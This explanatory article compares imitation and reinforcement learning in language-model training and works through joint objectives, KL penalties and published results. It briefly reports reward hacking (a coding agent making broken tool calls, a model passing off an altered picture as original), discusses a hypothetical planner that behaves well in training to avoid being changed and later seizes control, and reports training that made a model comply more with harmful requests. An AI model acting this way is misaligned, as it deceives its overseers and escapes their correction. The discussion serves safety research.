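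Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, ran an experiment on language models similar to the block-tower one. They fine-tuned four models of different sizes on the same 20,480 maths problems, with long worked solutions from a stronger model. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, rose from 77.8% to 95.1% on a maths test, and from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming test, although the training data contained no programming. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on the maths test. Its average answer grew from about 1,700 tokens to 16,800, so it had copied the length of the demonstrations but not the skill. When it was trained instead on shorter solutions, with the exploratory reasoning removed, it scored 59.5%, almost the same as before training.

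The larger student seems to have learned procedures as well as content. When Ren and colleagues trained it instead on solutions to a simple number game that included trial, error and backtracking, its maths score still reached 91.5%. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small students tend to learn more from small teachers, and large students from large ones. Small models already specialised in maths had less trouble learning from a strong teacher, so missing knowledge may matter as much as size.

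A model trained by imitation can even outperform the model it imitates. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a student model imitated the reasoning of a teacher that was less than a quarter of its size and scored lower than the student on both tests used. The student improved from about 60% to 79% on one test and from 40% to 62.5% on the other. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse simple models in which this happens. In one mechanism, the student learns the easy, task-specific part from the teacher and supplies the harder part from its own pretraining. The robot in the block-tower example cannot do this, because it lacks the ability that the demonstration depends on. Christiano's argument therefore applies most strongly where the learner is weaker than its demonstrator in a way that matters for the task.

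### Which method copes better with new tasks?

Another complaint about imitation is that it teaches a model to repeat its examples, while reinforcement teaches it the task. The best-known evidence is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025), which gave one model some initial SFT and then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement. In one task, a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model had to find a route through city streets, using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt stated the new rules each time. Accuracy per step in the navigation test was 80.8% before the extra training, 91.8% after reinforcement and 1.3% after more SFT.

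Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT, they tested models on prompts that renamed the moves, but scored the answers by the old names. One model succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still solve the puzzle but was not following the new instructions. Every training prompt had the same instructions, so the model never had to use them. When Lin and colleagues varied the move names during training, success with unfamiliar names rose from zero to between 84% and 92%. Adding worked reasoning to the training examples also helped with harder puzzles.

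The table gives results from both studies and from a comparison by Ren and colleagues, who used each method to train the 14-billion-parameter model on the same questions. For Lin and colleagues, the imitation column gives results from training with varied prompts and worked reasoning.

| Study | Test | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Navigation with new direction words | 1.3% | 91.8% |
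| Chu and colleagues | Card game with new card values | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Lin and colleagues | Sokoban with moves renamed as arbitrary symbols (Qwen model) | 100% | 55% |
| Lin and colleagues | Sokoban with a larger grid and two boxes (Qwen model) | 40% | 10% |
| Lin and colleagues | Card game with five cards (Llama model) | 23% | 37% |
| Ren and colleagues | Maths, as in training | 95.1% | 86.6% |
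| Ren and colleagues | Programming, not in training | 55.1% | 44.0% |

Imitation wins most of the later comparisons, but the student only had to copy good behaviour that another model had already found. Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from a model they had first trained by reinforcement on each task, and kept only its correct answers. Ren and colleagues took theirs from a model more than twice the student's size, and did not match the total computation of the two methods.

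Reinforcement learning still outperforms SFT in much of the recent literature. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found it consistently better for translating legal texts, and cites a study of medical questions in which reinforcement learning scored 8 percentage points higher than SFT on unfamiliar data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) traces the gap to the training data and tries to close it by filtering the examples. That explanation fits the results of Lin and colleagues. A developer with excellent, varied demonstrations may not need reinforcement learning to train a model that can handle new tasks, but few developers have such demonstrations for everything they want a model to do.

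### What goes wrong with reward alone

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already sometimes produces. If one attempt in a million succeeds, the model needs about a million attempts to get one reward. Until then, every attempt gets the same score, so none is above the baseline and the parameters do not change. Demonstrations that raise the success rate to one in a hundred reduce this to about a hundred attempts.

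When Chu and colleagues skipped SFT and applied reinforcement directly to the card game, every run failed to improve. Without SFT, the model wrote long, rambling answers from which the scoring program could not extract a solution. Lin and colleagues had the same trouble, but only ten steps of SFT were enough to get reinforcement started. Chu and colleagues point out that DeepSeek managed without SFT on a different base model. But such a model has already been through pretraining, which is imitation on a huge scale. Too much SFT is also a problem. When Chu and colleagues started from a model that had overlearned the old card values, reinforcement could not teach it to use new ones.

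The other weakness of pure reinforcement learning is that it reinforces whatever the judge rewards by mistake, as when Cursor's coding agent learned to make broken tool calls. Using a judge more intelligent than the model does not fully solve this, because the judge may still have less information about where an output came from. In Christiano's example, a model asked to draw an original picture instead alters an existing one. The model needs to look at only one picture to do this, but the judge would have to compare the result with every existing picture to detect it. An imitation loss does not solve this problem either, because a copied drawing can also look like an honest artist's work. But it does discourage the many tricks that no demonstrator would use.

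### Would a good imitation of people be safe?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that training a very capable model only to imitate people rules out the worst outcomes. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A model that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating people very badly, and an advanced imitator should do better than that.

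Most of the six opposing arguments that Cohen and Hutter discuss involve a planner that forms inside the imitator and pursues its own goals. The AI researcher David Krueger, for instance, argues that "do this optimally" is often simpler than "do this as a human would". A learner that favours simple explanations might therefore settle on optimal planning, which for many goals would include seizing control. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever planned that way, so the training data contradict the explanation. Krueger answers that a neural network doesn't compare finished explanations. It may learn to plan before it learns human limits, and it could be dangerous in between.

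Evan Hubinger and colleagues describe a planner that imitates well during training to avoid being changed, then acts on its own goals once it is in use. Cohen and Hutter object that such a planner would do nothing useful during training except let the imitating part of the network run, so training should tend to replace it with something simpler. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how future networks are built.

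Critics also worry that a dangerous planner might be built before a safe imitator, because the imitator has to reproduce human values and judgment accurately, while the planner could work with only a rough model of people. One reply is that the imitator needs to predict people only in the situations it will encounter.

Cohen and Hutter's argument seems strong for an accurate imitator, but Christiano's objection is about accuracy. A model that cannot match people exactly is not guaranteed to do only what they would do. Cohen and Hutter's argument also doesn't carry over to a joint objective, which brings back some of the pressure to be as effective as possible. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learners that plan over the long term, which they regard as an extinction risk.

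### Five reasons to use both

Developers combine imitation and reward for several reasons, which call for different examples and different amounts of imitation.

The most common reason to combine imitation with reinforcement learning is to help the model find reward sooner. Imitation only has to continue until some of the model's attempts succeed, and the developer can then reduce or remove its weight. Lin and colleagues, for example, used ten steps of SFT this way.

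Another reason to combine them is to surpass or adapt the demonstration. The slow robot needs a reward for a standing tower, and the imitation objective must be weak enough for the robot to do things the person never did. The demonstrations still show it what a tower is and how to pick up a block.

A developer may also want the model to keep its earlier abilities, in which case training should keep it close to what it was before. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small language model on maths, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated skills. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the old skills much better than SFT, even without a KL penalty. How much the model forgot closely followed the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task.

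Shenfeld and colleagues used a toy task to examine why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any even digit if the one shown was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. Reinforcement learning strengthened whichever correct answers the network already favoured, while SFT pulled it towards an arbitrary set of correct labels. When the researchers chose labels as close as possible to the network's existing habits, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. How well imitation preserves old abilities thus depends on how closely the examples resemble what the model already does.

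Keeping a model near behaviour that people accept is different from keeping it near its old behaviour, which may not be acceptable. The first requires examples of acceptable conduct in the situations where the reward might go wrong, and good examples of something else are not enough. After Ren and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model on long maths solutions, the share of harmful requests it fully complied with rose from 20.0% to 53.7%. Training on solutions to the same problems with the exploratory reasoning removed raised it only to 23.3%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles, and treated its own refusal as one.

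Finally, a model that works alongside people may need to be predictable to them. Drivers keep to one side of the road because everyone else does, and a car on the other side would be dangerous even though neither side is inherently better. To be predictable, the model should copy the habits of the people it will work with, including arbitrary ones.

The best mix can depend on the kind of output. *RLSR* (2025) compared reinforcement learning alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone tended to do better on classification, while the combination scored higher on one test of open-ended writing in five out of six cases.

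Imitation and reward can also favor different actions. Suppose a hospital robot carries supplies along a corridor. Its demonstrators kept to the right on 98% of trips and to the left on 2%, and going left saves four seconds. The developer gives the robot one point for each second saved and subtracts a weight times KL(robot, demonstrators). If the robot has to settle on one side, always keeping right gives a divergence of 0.02 and always going left gives 3.91. Going left therefore scores higher when the weight is below $4/3.89$, or about 1.03.

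The weight on imitation should be lower at night, when the corridor is empty and the developer wants the robot to outperform its demonstrators, than during the day, when people walking towards the robot expect it to keep right. A developer who could record every near-collision could penalize those in the reward instead, and keep the imitation weight low during the day as well.

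## Ways to build a joint objective

In the hospital robot example, the developer subtracted a weighted KL divergence from the reward. Other developers add an imitation loss to a reinforcement loss, maximise reward subject to a limit on the imitation loss, or apply one likelihood loss to a pool of demonstrations and the model's own successful outputs. Some of these constructions are the same objective in different notation, but others produce very different models from the same examples and rewards.

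A small example shows the differences. A model can answer a question with A, B or C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's probability, $d(y)$ | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Reward, $r(y)$ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The reward for C is too high, and the demonstrator almost never gives C. The developer wants the model to shift from A towards B without giving C more often. Pure imitation reproduces the demonstrator's probabilities, while pure reinforcement learning eventually makes the model give C every time.

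### A weighted sum of losses

The simplest joint objective adds the two losses, with a weight $w$ on imitation. If $\pi(y)$ is the model's probability of answer $y$, the sum is

$$L = -\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; w \sum_y d(y) \log \pi(y)$$

The first term of $L$ is the negative expected reward, estimated during training from the model's own answers. The second term is the cross-entropy on the demonstrator's answers. Since cross-entropy equals KL(demonstrator, model) plus a constant, lowering $L$ is the same as raising the expected reward minus $w$ times KL(demonstrator, model).

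To find the optimum, imagine moving a little probability from one answer to another. At the best distribution no such move helps, so extra probability must be worth the same amount, $c$, on every answer. Differentiating gives that worth:

$$r(y) + w\,\frac{d(y)}{\pi(y)} = c \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(y) = \frac{w\, d(y)}{c - r(y)}$$

The probabilities have to add up to 1, which fixes $c$. With $w = 0.1$, $c$ is 1.0015, and the model produces A 12% of the time, B 19% and C 69%.

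The term $w\,d(y)/\pi(y)$ acts as a bonus that grows as the answer's probability falls. C's reward is 1.0, so it needs almost no bonus to reach 1.0015. A needs a bonus of about 0.5, which it gets when its probability falls to 0.06/0.5, or 12%. B needs about 0.2, so its probability settles at roughly 0.039/0.2, or 20%. C gets the remaining probability.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Completion Learning for Language Models*, trained models to write an answer and then an assessment of it, including a prediction of its score. Their loss is the sum of the cross-entropy on example answers, the cross-entropy on example assessments and a reinforcement loss, each with a weight of 1. After training, the model stops before the assessment, so the assessment adds no computation when the model is used.

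With agents that call tools, the developer also has to decide which tokens the model should copy. *PACT* (2026), which combines both losses for such agents, excludes the text returned by tools from the imitation loss, so the model still reads search results but doesn't learn to write them.

### A limit on the imitation loss

A developer can also fix how much imitation loss is acceptable and maximise reward within that limit:

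$$\max_\pi \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad -\sum_y d(y) \log \pi(y) \le \ell$$

In the example, a perfect copy of the demonstrator has an imitation loss of 0.72, the lowest possible. Limiting the loss to 1.00 gives A 31%, B 49% and C 20%. A limit of 1.92 gives 12%, 19% and 69%, the same as the weighted sum with $w = 0.1$. In general, whenever the limit has any effect, some weight produces the same optimum. That weight is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of imitation loss (in optimisation theory, a Lagrange multiplier).

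The two forms behave differently when the reward is rescaled. If the developer doubles all three rewards and keeps $w = 0.1$, C rises from 69% to 84%, because imitation now counts half as much relative to reward. Under a limit of 1.92, C stays at 69%. Comparisons between answers don't determine a reward model's scale, so a limit is easier to reuse with another reward model.

A limit on the imitation loss is hard to choose and enforce. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on human writing, so a developer would have to start from something measurable, such as the SFT model's loss on examples it has not seen. The developer must also find the weight on the imitation loss that meets the limit, usually by raising the weight during training when the loss is too high and lowering it otherwise.

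### A KL penalty inside the reward

The hospital robot's penalty used KL(model, demonstrator), the opposite direction from the weighted sum. With a coefficient $b$, the objective is

$$J = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; b \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{d(y)}$$

The reward and the penalty are both averaged over the model's own answers, so the developer can combine them into a single reward for each sampled answer, $r(y) - b \log(\pi(y)/d(y))$. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximize the average of this combined reward. In practice, $d(y)$ is the probability that a reference policy assigns to the answer.

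The optimum follows from a rearrangement. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{d(y)\, e^{r(y)/b}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y d(y)\, e^{r(y)/b}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = b \log(\pi^*(y)/d(y)) + b \log Z$. Substituting this into $J$ cancels $d(y)$ and leaves

$$J = b \log Z - b\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on the model, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the demonstrator's distribution multiplied by $e^{r/b}$ and rescaled to sum to 1.

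At $b = 0.1$, the factor $e^{r/b}$ is 148 for A, 2,981 for B and 22,026 for C. Multiplying by the demonstrator's probabilities gives 89, 1,163 and 220, so the model produces A 6% of the time, B 79% and C 15%. After the penalty, all three answers have the same net score, 0.73, so shifting more probability between them would not improve the objective.

Halving $b$ squares the factors. At $b = 0.05$, C reaches 58% and A almost disappears. C overtakes B when $b$ drops below about 0.055, so a fairly small change in the coefficient can switch the model's most frequent answer from the one the developer hoped for to the one the reward overrates. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports trying coefficients from 0.01 to 0.05 on language models. Those values are not comparable with $b$ here because the output ranges of reward models vary widely.

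### Why the direction matters

The table gives the optimum under each penalty.

| Penalty | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(model, demonstrator) | 1 | 52.5% | 46.1% | 1.4% |
| KL(model, demonstrator) | 0.1 | 6.0% | 79.0% | 15.0% |
| KL(model, demonstrator) | 0.05 | 0.2% | 41.6% | 58.2% |
| KL(demonstrator, model) | 1 | 52.4% | 46.1% | 1.5% |
| KL(demonstrator, model) | 0.1 | 12.0% | 19.4% | 68.7% |
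| KL(demonstrator, model) | 0.05 | 6.0% | 9.7% | 84.3% |

The direction of the KL term hardly matters at a weight of 1, because the model stays close to the demonstrator either way, but it matters a great deal at 0.1. KL(model, demonstrator) penalizes each answer by the log of how many times more often the model gives it than the demonstrator does. If the demonstrator gives an answer 1% of the time and the model gives it 69% of the time, the penalty each time the model gives it is $0.1 \times \ln 69$, or 0.42, which is more than C's advantage over B.

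KL(demonstrator, model) averages over the demonstrator's answers, only one in a hundred of which is C. It penalizes the model for giving A and B too little probability, but adds no separate penalty for giving C too much. The model therefore gives A a probability of 12%, twice as much as under the other penalty, and gives C most of the rest.

The contrast is sharper if the demonstrator gives C only once in 10,000 answers and B makes up the difference. At a weight of 0.1, C's share at the optimum then falls from 15% to 0.2% under KL(model, demonstrator), but only from 69% to 68% under KL(demonstrator, model). Training might take a long time to reach these optima because the model almost never gives C at first, but the KL(demonstrator, model) term itself does very little to keep C rare.

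An added cross-entropy loss is good at preserving behaviour the demonstrator shows but weak at preventing behaviour the demonstrator avoids. A developer who needs both can also include a KL penalty, as Fei and colleagues did, with a coefficient of 0.04 alongside their two imitation losses.

### One likelihood loss on a mixture

Song and colleagues put everything into a single cross-entropy loss. Training data comes partly from fixed text and partly from the model's own answers, of which only the correct ones count:

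$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \pi(y)\right], \qquad q = f\, d + (1-f)\, \pi^+$$

Here $f$ is the share of demonstrations, and $\pi^+$ is the distribution of the model's successful answers, which is held fixed during each update. Ordinary staged training is the special case where $f$ starts at 1 and then drops to 0.

To apply this to the example, treat each reward as the chance that a checker accepts the answer. A model that starts as a perfect copy of the demonstrator gets 62% of its answers accepted. Among those, A makes up 48%, B 50% and C 1.6%. Mixing in 10% demonstrations gives a target of 49% A, 49% B and 1.5% C. The model fits this target, generates new answers, and the process repeats, with C's share growing from round to round. It stops when the model matches its own target:

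$$\pi(y) = f\, d(y) + (1-f)\,\frac{\pi(y)\, r(y)}{\bar r} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(y) = \frac{f\, d(y)}{1 - (1-f)\, r(y)/\bar r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the model's average reward. With $f = 0.1$, this gives A 12%, B 19% and C 69%, almost exactly the result of the weighted sum with $w = 0.1$. The match is no accident. For a single question, a mixture with share $f$ has the same optimum as a weighted sum with $w = f \bar r/(1-f)$, and $\bar r$ ends up at 0.90.

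The formula also keeps each answer's probability at or above $f\,d(y)$, so A can't fall below 6%. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives a similar rule for a simplified model with one old and one new behaviour. Cross-entropy training on the new data alone eventually removes the old behaviour completely, but replacing a fraction $\lambda$ of the data with old samples keeps the old behaviour's share at $\lambda$.

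When there are many questions, Song and colleagues weight each correct answer by 1 divided by the pass rate, the fraction of attempts at that question that are correct. Suppose the model attempts two questions eight times each and gets the harder one right once and the easier one right four times. The single correct answer to the harder question gets a weight of 8, and each of the four correct answers to the easier one gets a weight of 2, so both questions have a total weight of 8. Under REINFORCE without a baseline, every correct answer would have the same weight, and the easier question would count four times as much.

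This weighting comes from an earlier method, maximum likelihood reinforcement learning (MaxRL), which raises the logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate. The derivative of $\log p$ is the derivative of $p$ divided by $p$, which gives the weight. If all attempts fail, there is nothing to imitate, so the question has no effect. With eight attempts, a question that the model solves 1% of the time therefore gets about 8% of the full weight on average, compared with 1% under REINFORCE.

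A mixture and a weighted sum also weight the data differently. If a batch contains 1,000 demonstration tokens and 9,000 generated tokens, a shared loss averaged over all of them gives the demonstrations a tenth of the weight. Adding separate losses, each averaged over its own source, gives the demonstrations half the weight unless the developer sets another coefficient. Song and colleagues compared the two methods using the same data and starting model. They found that the shared loss did better on two of three sets of puzzles, while separate losses often did better on the third. Separate losses took more tuning because their best coefficient changed from one configuration to another.

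Some reasoning methods use no demonstrations and instead add a likelihood loss on the model's own successes. *VAPO* (2025) adds this loss to a variant of PPO with a weight of 0.1. The trained model scored 60 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 54 without the loss. A re-implementation of VAPO described in *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) stopped improving after about 200 steps. This kind of loss gives the model no information about how people behave.

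### Early joint losses

Researchers used joint losses for game-playing agents before they used them for chatbots. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, worked with agents that estimate a value $Q(s, a)$, the total future reward expected after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and usually choose the action with the highest value. Their loss has four parts:

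$$L = L_{\text{one step}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{ten steps}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{size}}$$

The first part compares each value with the next reward plus the best value in the following situation, and the second does the same over ten steps. $L_{\text{size}}$ keeps the network's parameters small. In the imitation part, $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action and $l$ is a margin, zero for that action and positive for all others:

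$$L_{\text{imitation}} = \max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + l(a_E, a) \right] - Q(s, a_E)$$

Suppose the demonstrator went left, left has a value of 5.0, right has a value of 4.5, and the margin is 0.8. The loss is then (4.5 + 0.8) − 5.0 = 0.3. Once right falls to 4.2, the loss is zero and no longer changes the values. Cross-entropy would keep raising the probability of going left.

Hester and colleagues first trained an agent on human demonstrations, then let it play. They kept the demonstrations in its memory permanently and applied an imitation loss to them throughout, but not to the agent's own play. A demonstration shows only one action per situation, so the agent has no data on the others. Without the imitation loss, training would pick whichever untried action happened to have the highest estimated value and spread the error in that estimate to earlier situations.

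In 41 of 42 Atari games, the joint agent scored better over the first million steps than a strong reinforcement learner trained without demonstrations, which needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The joint agent also had a higher mean score than pure imitation in 39 games and beat the best human demonstration in 14.

These agents could see the game's score. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) replaced the score with a reward model trained on comparisons of short clips, as in the backflip study, and kept the margin loss on demonstrations. The effect of that loss's weight depends on the size of the reward, so they rescaled the reward model's output every 100,000 steps.

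In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the true score, which made it practical to test many conditions. The method beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and outperformed humans in two. It typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent rarely finds points by chance, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

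Combining demonstrations with a learned reward can do worse than using the better of the two alone. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, a racing game in which the human expert was fairly poor and every trained agent surpassed human play. In Private Eye, the learned reward hurt performance, and pure imitation scored higher than the basic joint method.

OpenAI brought a joint objective to language models with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Reinforcement learning from ratings had made the model worse on some public language tests. OpenAI therefore added a cross-entropy term on ordinary pretraining text, and trained the model to maximise

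$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - b \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\left[ \log \pi(z) \right]$$

The objective uses both directions of KL divergence, each on different text. The penalty with coefficient $b$ keeps answers to users close to those of the SFT model, and the term with coefficient $\gamma$ preserves the model's ability to predict web pages and books. With both terms, the model's performance on the public tests dropped only slightly.

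The pretraining term is an imitation loss, but it provides no examples of how to answer the user's question. It affects those answers only indirectly, because the same parameters produce both the answers and the pretraining text. In the three-answer example, the demonstrations and the reward concerned the same question. When they don't, the formulas for the optimum no longer describe how the imitation term affects the rewarded answers.

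### Single-stage training for reasoning

Many recent joint objectives are designed to teach models mathematical reasoning. The demonstrations are usually worked solutions from a stronger model, and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer.

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, argue that SFT and reinforcement learning are two ways of pursuing one objective. They write it as expected reward minus a weight $\mu$ times KL(demonstrator, model), the same as the weighted sum above. Its gradient is

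$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) \right] + \mu\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim d}\left[ \nabla \log \pi(y) \right]$$

They then rewrite the updates of many published methods in a common form:

$$\text{mask} \times \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \times \hat A \times \nabla \pi$$

The mask switches off updates that look unsafe, and the advantage $\hat A$ measures how good the output was. The denominator $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ determines how strongly training pushes on unlikely tokens, and is not the reference policy of a KL penalty. SFT divides by the model's current probability, so if a demonstrated token has a probability of 1%, SFT multiplies the raw derivative by 100. Some methods that learn from demonstrations through a reward set the denominator to 1, and they barely move the model towards unlikely tokens.

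The earlier paper *Fast Policy Learning Through Imitation and Reinforcement* (Cheng, Yan and colleagues, 2018) described several imitation and reinforcement methods as variations on one optimisation algorithm. It also introduced a method that ran a small, random number of imitation steps before switching to reinforcement, and could learn to outperform a flawed expert.

Lv and colleagues conclude that the two losses can be trained together "without intrinsic conflict". This is true in the sense that their sum is a well-defined objective, but the two losses can still have different optima. In the three-answer example, imitation is optimal when A has 60% probability and reward is optimal when A has none, so the result of joint training depends on the weight $\mu$.

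Hybrid Post-Training (HPT) chooses between the imitation and reinforcement losses for each question, rather than adding them, based on how many of the model's eight attempts are correct. The Qwen models learned from the demonstration if all eight attempts failed and by reinforcement otherwise. A Llama model learned by reinforcement only if more than two attempts were correct.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, do add the losses. SRFT stands for supervised reinforcement fine-tuning. In a preliminary experiment, they found that running SFT after reinforcement reduced average maths accuracy from 49.4% to 37.4%, so they looked for a way to do both at once. Their loss can be written as

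$$L = -w_{\text{SFT}}\, \mathbb{E}_{D}[\log \pi(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{D}[\pi(y)\, \hat A(y)] - w_{\text{RL}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi(y^+)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi(y^-)]$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $y^+$ a correct answer from the model and $y^-$ an incorrect one. The first term is ordinary SFT. For the second, which training computes token by token, Fu and colleagues place the demonstration among the model's eight attempts and score it against the group. This term has a denominator of 1, so it mainly strengthens steps that the model already finds plausible. The last two terms raise the probability of the model's correct answers and lower that of its mistakes.

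The weights depend on the model's entropy $H$, which measures how spread out its choices are: $w_{\text{SFT}} = 0.5\,e^{-H}$ and $w_{\text{RL}} = 0.1\,e^{H}$. For example, at an entropy of 0.5, they are 0.30 and 0.16.

Fu and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-Math-7B model for 500 steps on 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Lv and colleagues started from the same model and ran their own versions of several methods. The table shows average accuracy on the five maths tests that both teams used. LUFFY is an earlier method that also places demonstrations among the model's attempts.

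| Method | Results from Fu and colleagues | Results from Lv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 54.3% | 48.8% |
| Reinforcement alone | 49.3% | 48.9% |
| SFT, then reinforcement | 54.5% | 51.5% |
| LUFFY | 55.5% | 55.3% |
| SRFT | 59.5% | 49.9% |
| HPT | not tested | 58.9% |

Each team's method scores highest in its own tests. The two results for SRFT differ by almost ten points. Lv and colleagues had to write their own code because the original was not public, and the method may be sensitive to implementation details. The size of HPT's lead also depends on the baseline. HPT is 7.4 points ahead of Lv and colleagues' two-stage training, but only 4.4 points ahead of Fu and colleagues' version. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, so it is still disputed whether single-stage training is better for reasoning.

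The case for SRFT's entropy weights is also weaker than it appears. Accuracy fell by 4.0 points when Fu and colleagues fixed $w_{\text{SFT}}$ at 1, and by 2.9 points when they fixed $w_{\text{RL}}$ at 1. But $w_{\text{SFT}}$ is normally $0.5\,e^{-H}$, which never exceeds 0.5, so fixing it at 1 at least doubles the weight on imitation. The 4.0-point drop could come from the larger weight as much as from keeping it constant. A constant near the average of the changing weight would have been a better test.

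### Unified and staged training compared

Song and colleagues applied the mixture to nearly all of training, including pretraining. In a controlled test, they trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch using three sources: 20 billion tokens of general text, 510 million tokens of worked solutions to logic puzzles, and reinforcement learning on new combinations of the steps in those solutions. Staged training used these sources in order, while unified training mixed the worked solutions into the last part of pretraining and kept them in the mixture during reinforcement learning.

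After reinforcement learning, the best unified models were more accurate than the best staged ones, both on puzzles like those in training and on larger ones. The staged model had been ahead on the basic puzzles before reinforcement learning, so a developer choosing between the two then would have picked the one that ended up worse. Mixing the solutions into pretraining preserved general abilities about as well as pretraining alone, while training on the solutions separately damaged those abilities.

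Staged training was more accurate than unified training at intermediate compute budgets, but less accurate at the smallest and largest. On the ordinary puzzles, staged training also often had better coverage, the share of questions that the model solves at least once in 16 attempts. The comparison of best models is slightly biased toward the unified method, because it picks the winner from six staged configurations and a larger number of unified ones, with two runs of each at the reinforcement stage.

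A second test used more realistic data. A 760-million-parameter model was trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, while 0.5% to 5% of its training tokens came from a general corpus of web text, code, mathematics and reasoning. Maths accuracy was about the same with and without the corpus. Every mixture improved the model's predictions on unseen text like that in the corpus, whereas staged training made them worse. However, coding accuracy fell as the share of corpus text rose.

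All the models then learned programming by the same reinforcement procedure. The unified models began with lower coding accuracy than the staged one but overtook it on both coding tests. The model with the largest share of corpus text, 5%, did best.

Song and colleagues also tried a KL penalty towards the starting model instead of the mixture. A larger penalty reduced the damage to text prediction, but the strongest one also substantially lowered maths accuracy and coverage. None of the penalties they tested matched the mixture at both improving maths and retaining knowledge. This is consistent with how the two methods work, since the penalty discourages the model from moving away from its old answers on the maths questions, while the mixture trains it on other material and leaves it free to change how it does maths.

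When Song and colleagues added pretraining text during reinforcement learning on the puzzles, the model predicted such text better, but its reasoning got worse in most comparisons. InstructGPT's objective also includes a pretraining term, and its benefit may not carry over to every task. No single mixture was best for everything. The experiments are small by current standards, and most use a single reinforcement learning task.

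### What model developers report

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a joint objective for a model with about a trillion parameters. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open models, added a loss that it named PTX after InstructGPT's pretraining term, but applied it to hand-selected, high-quality samples. The developers wanted to keep the model from forgetting these samples and from overfitting to the limited set of reinforcement learning tasks. They say the loss substantially improved performance across domains, but give no figures for training without it.

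Kimi K2's reinforcement loss also has a KL penalty of sorts built in. For each sampled answer, training minimises

$$\left( r(x,y) - \bar r(x) - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} \right)^2$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the answers sampled for that question, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated them and $\tau$ is a positive constant. The square is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{old}}$ times $e^{(r - \bar r)/\tau}$. That has the same form as the optimum under a KL(model, demonstrator) penalty, with the previous version of the model in the demonstrator's place. Since the previous version keeps changing, the penalty limits each step and not the total distance from where the model began. Only the PTX loss ties training to fixed examples.

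The reinforcement loss in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) has no PTX term. It limits how far each token's probability can move from its value under the previous policy and adds a squared penalty on the change. The report does not say whether the developers dropped the PTX loss, so they may have kept it.

Joint losses also appear in preference training. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to judge other models' answers, adding cross-entropy on the preferred response to the DPO loss with a weight of 1. The cross-entropy term excludes rejected responses to avoid making poor responses more likely.

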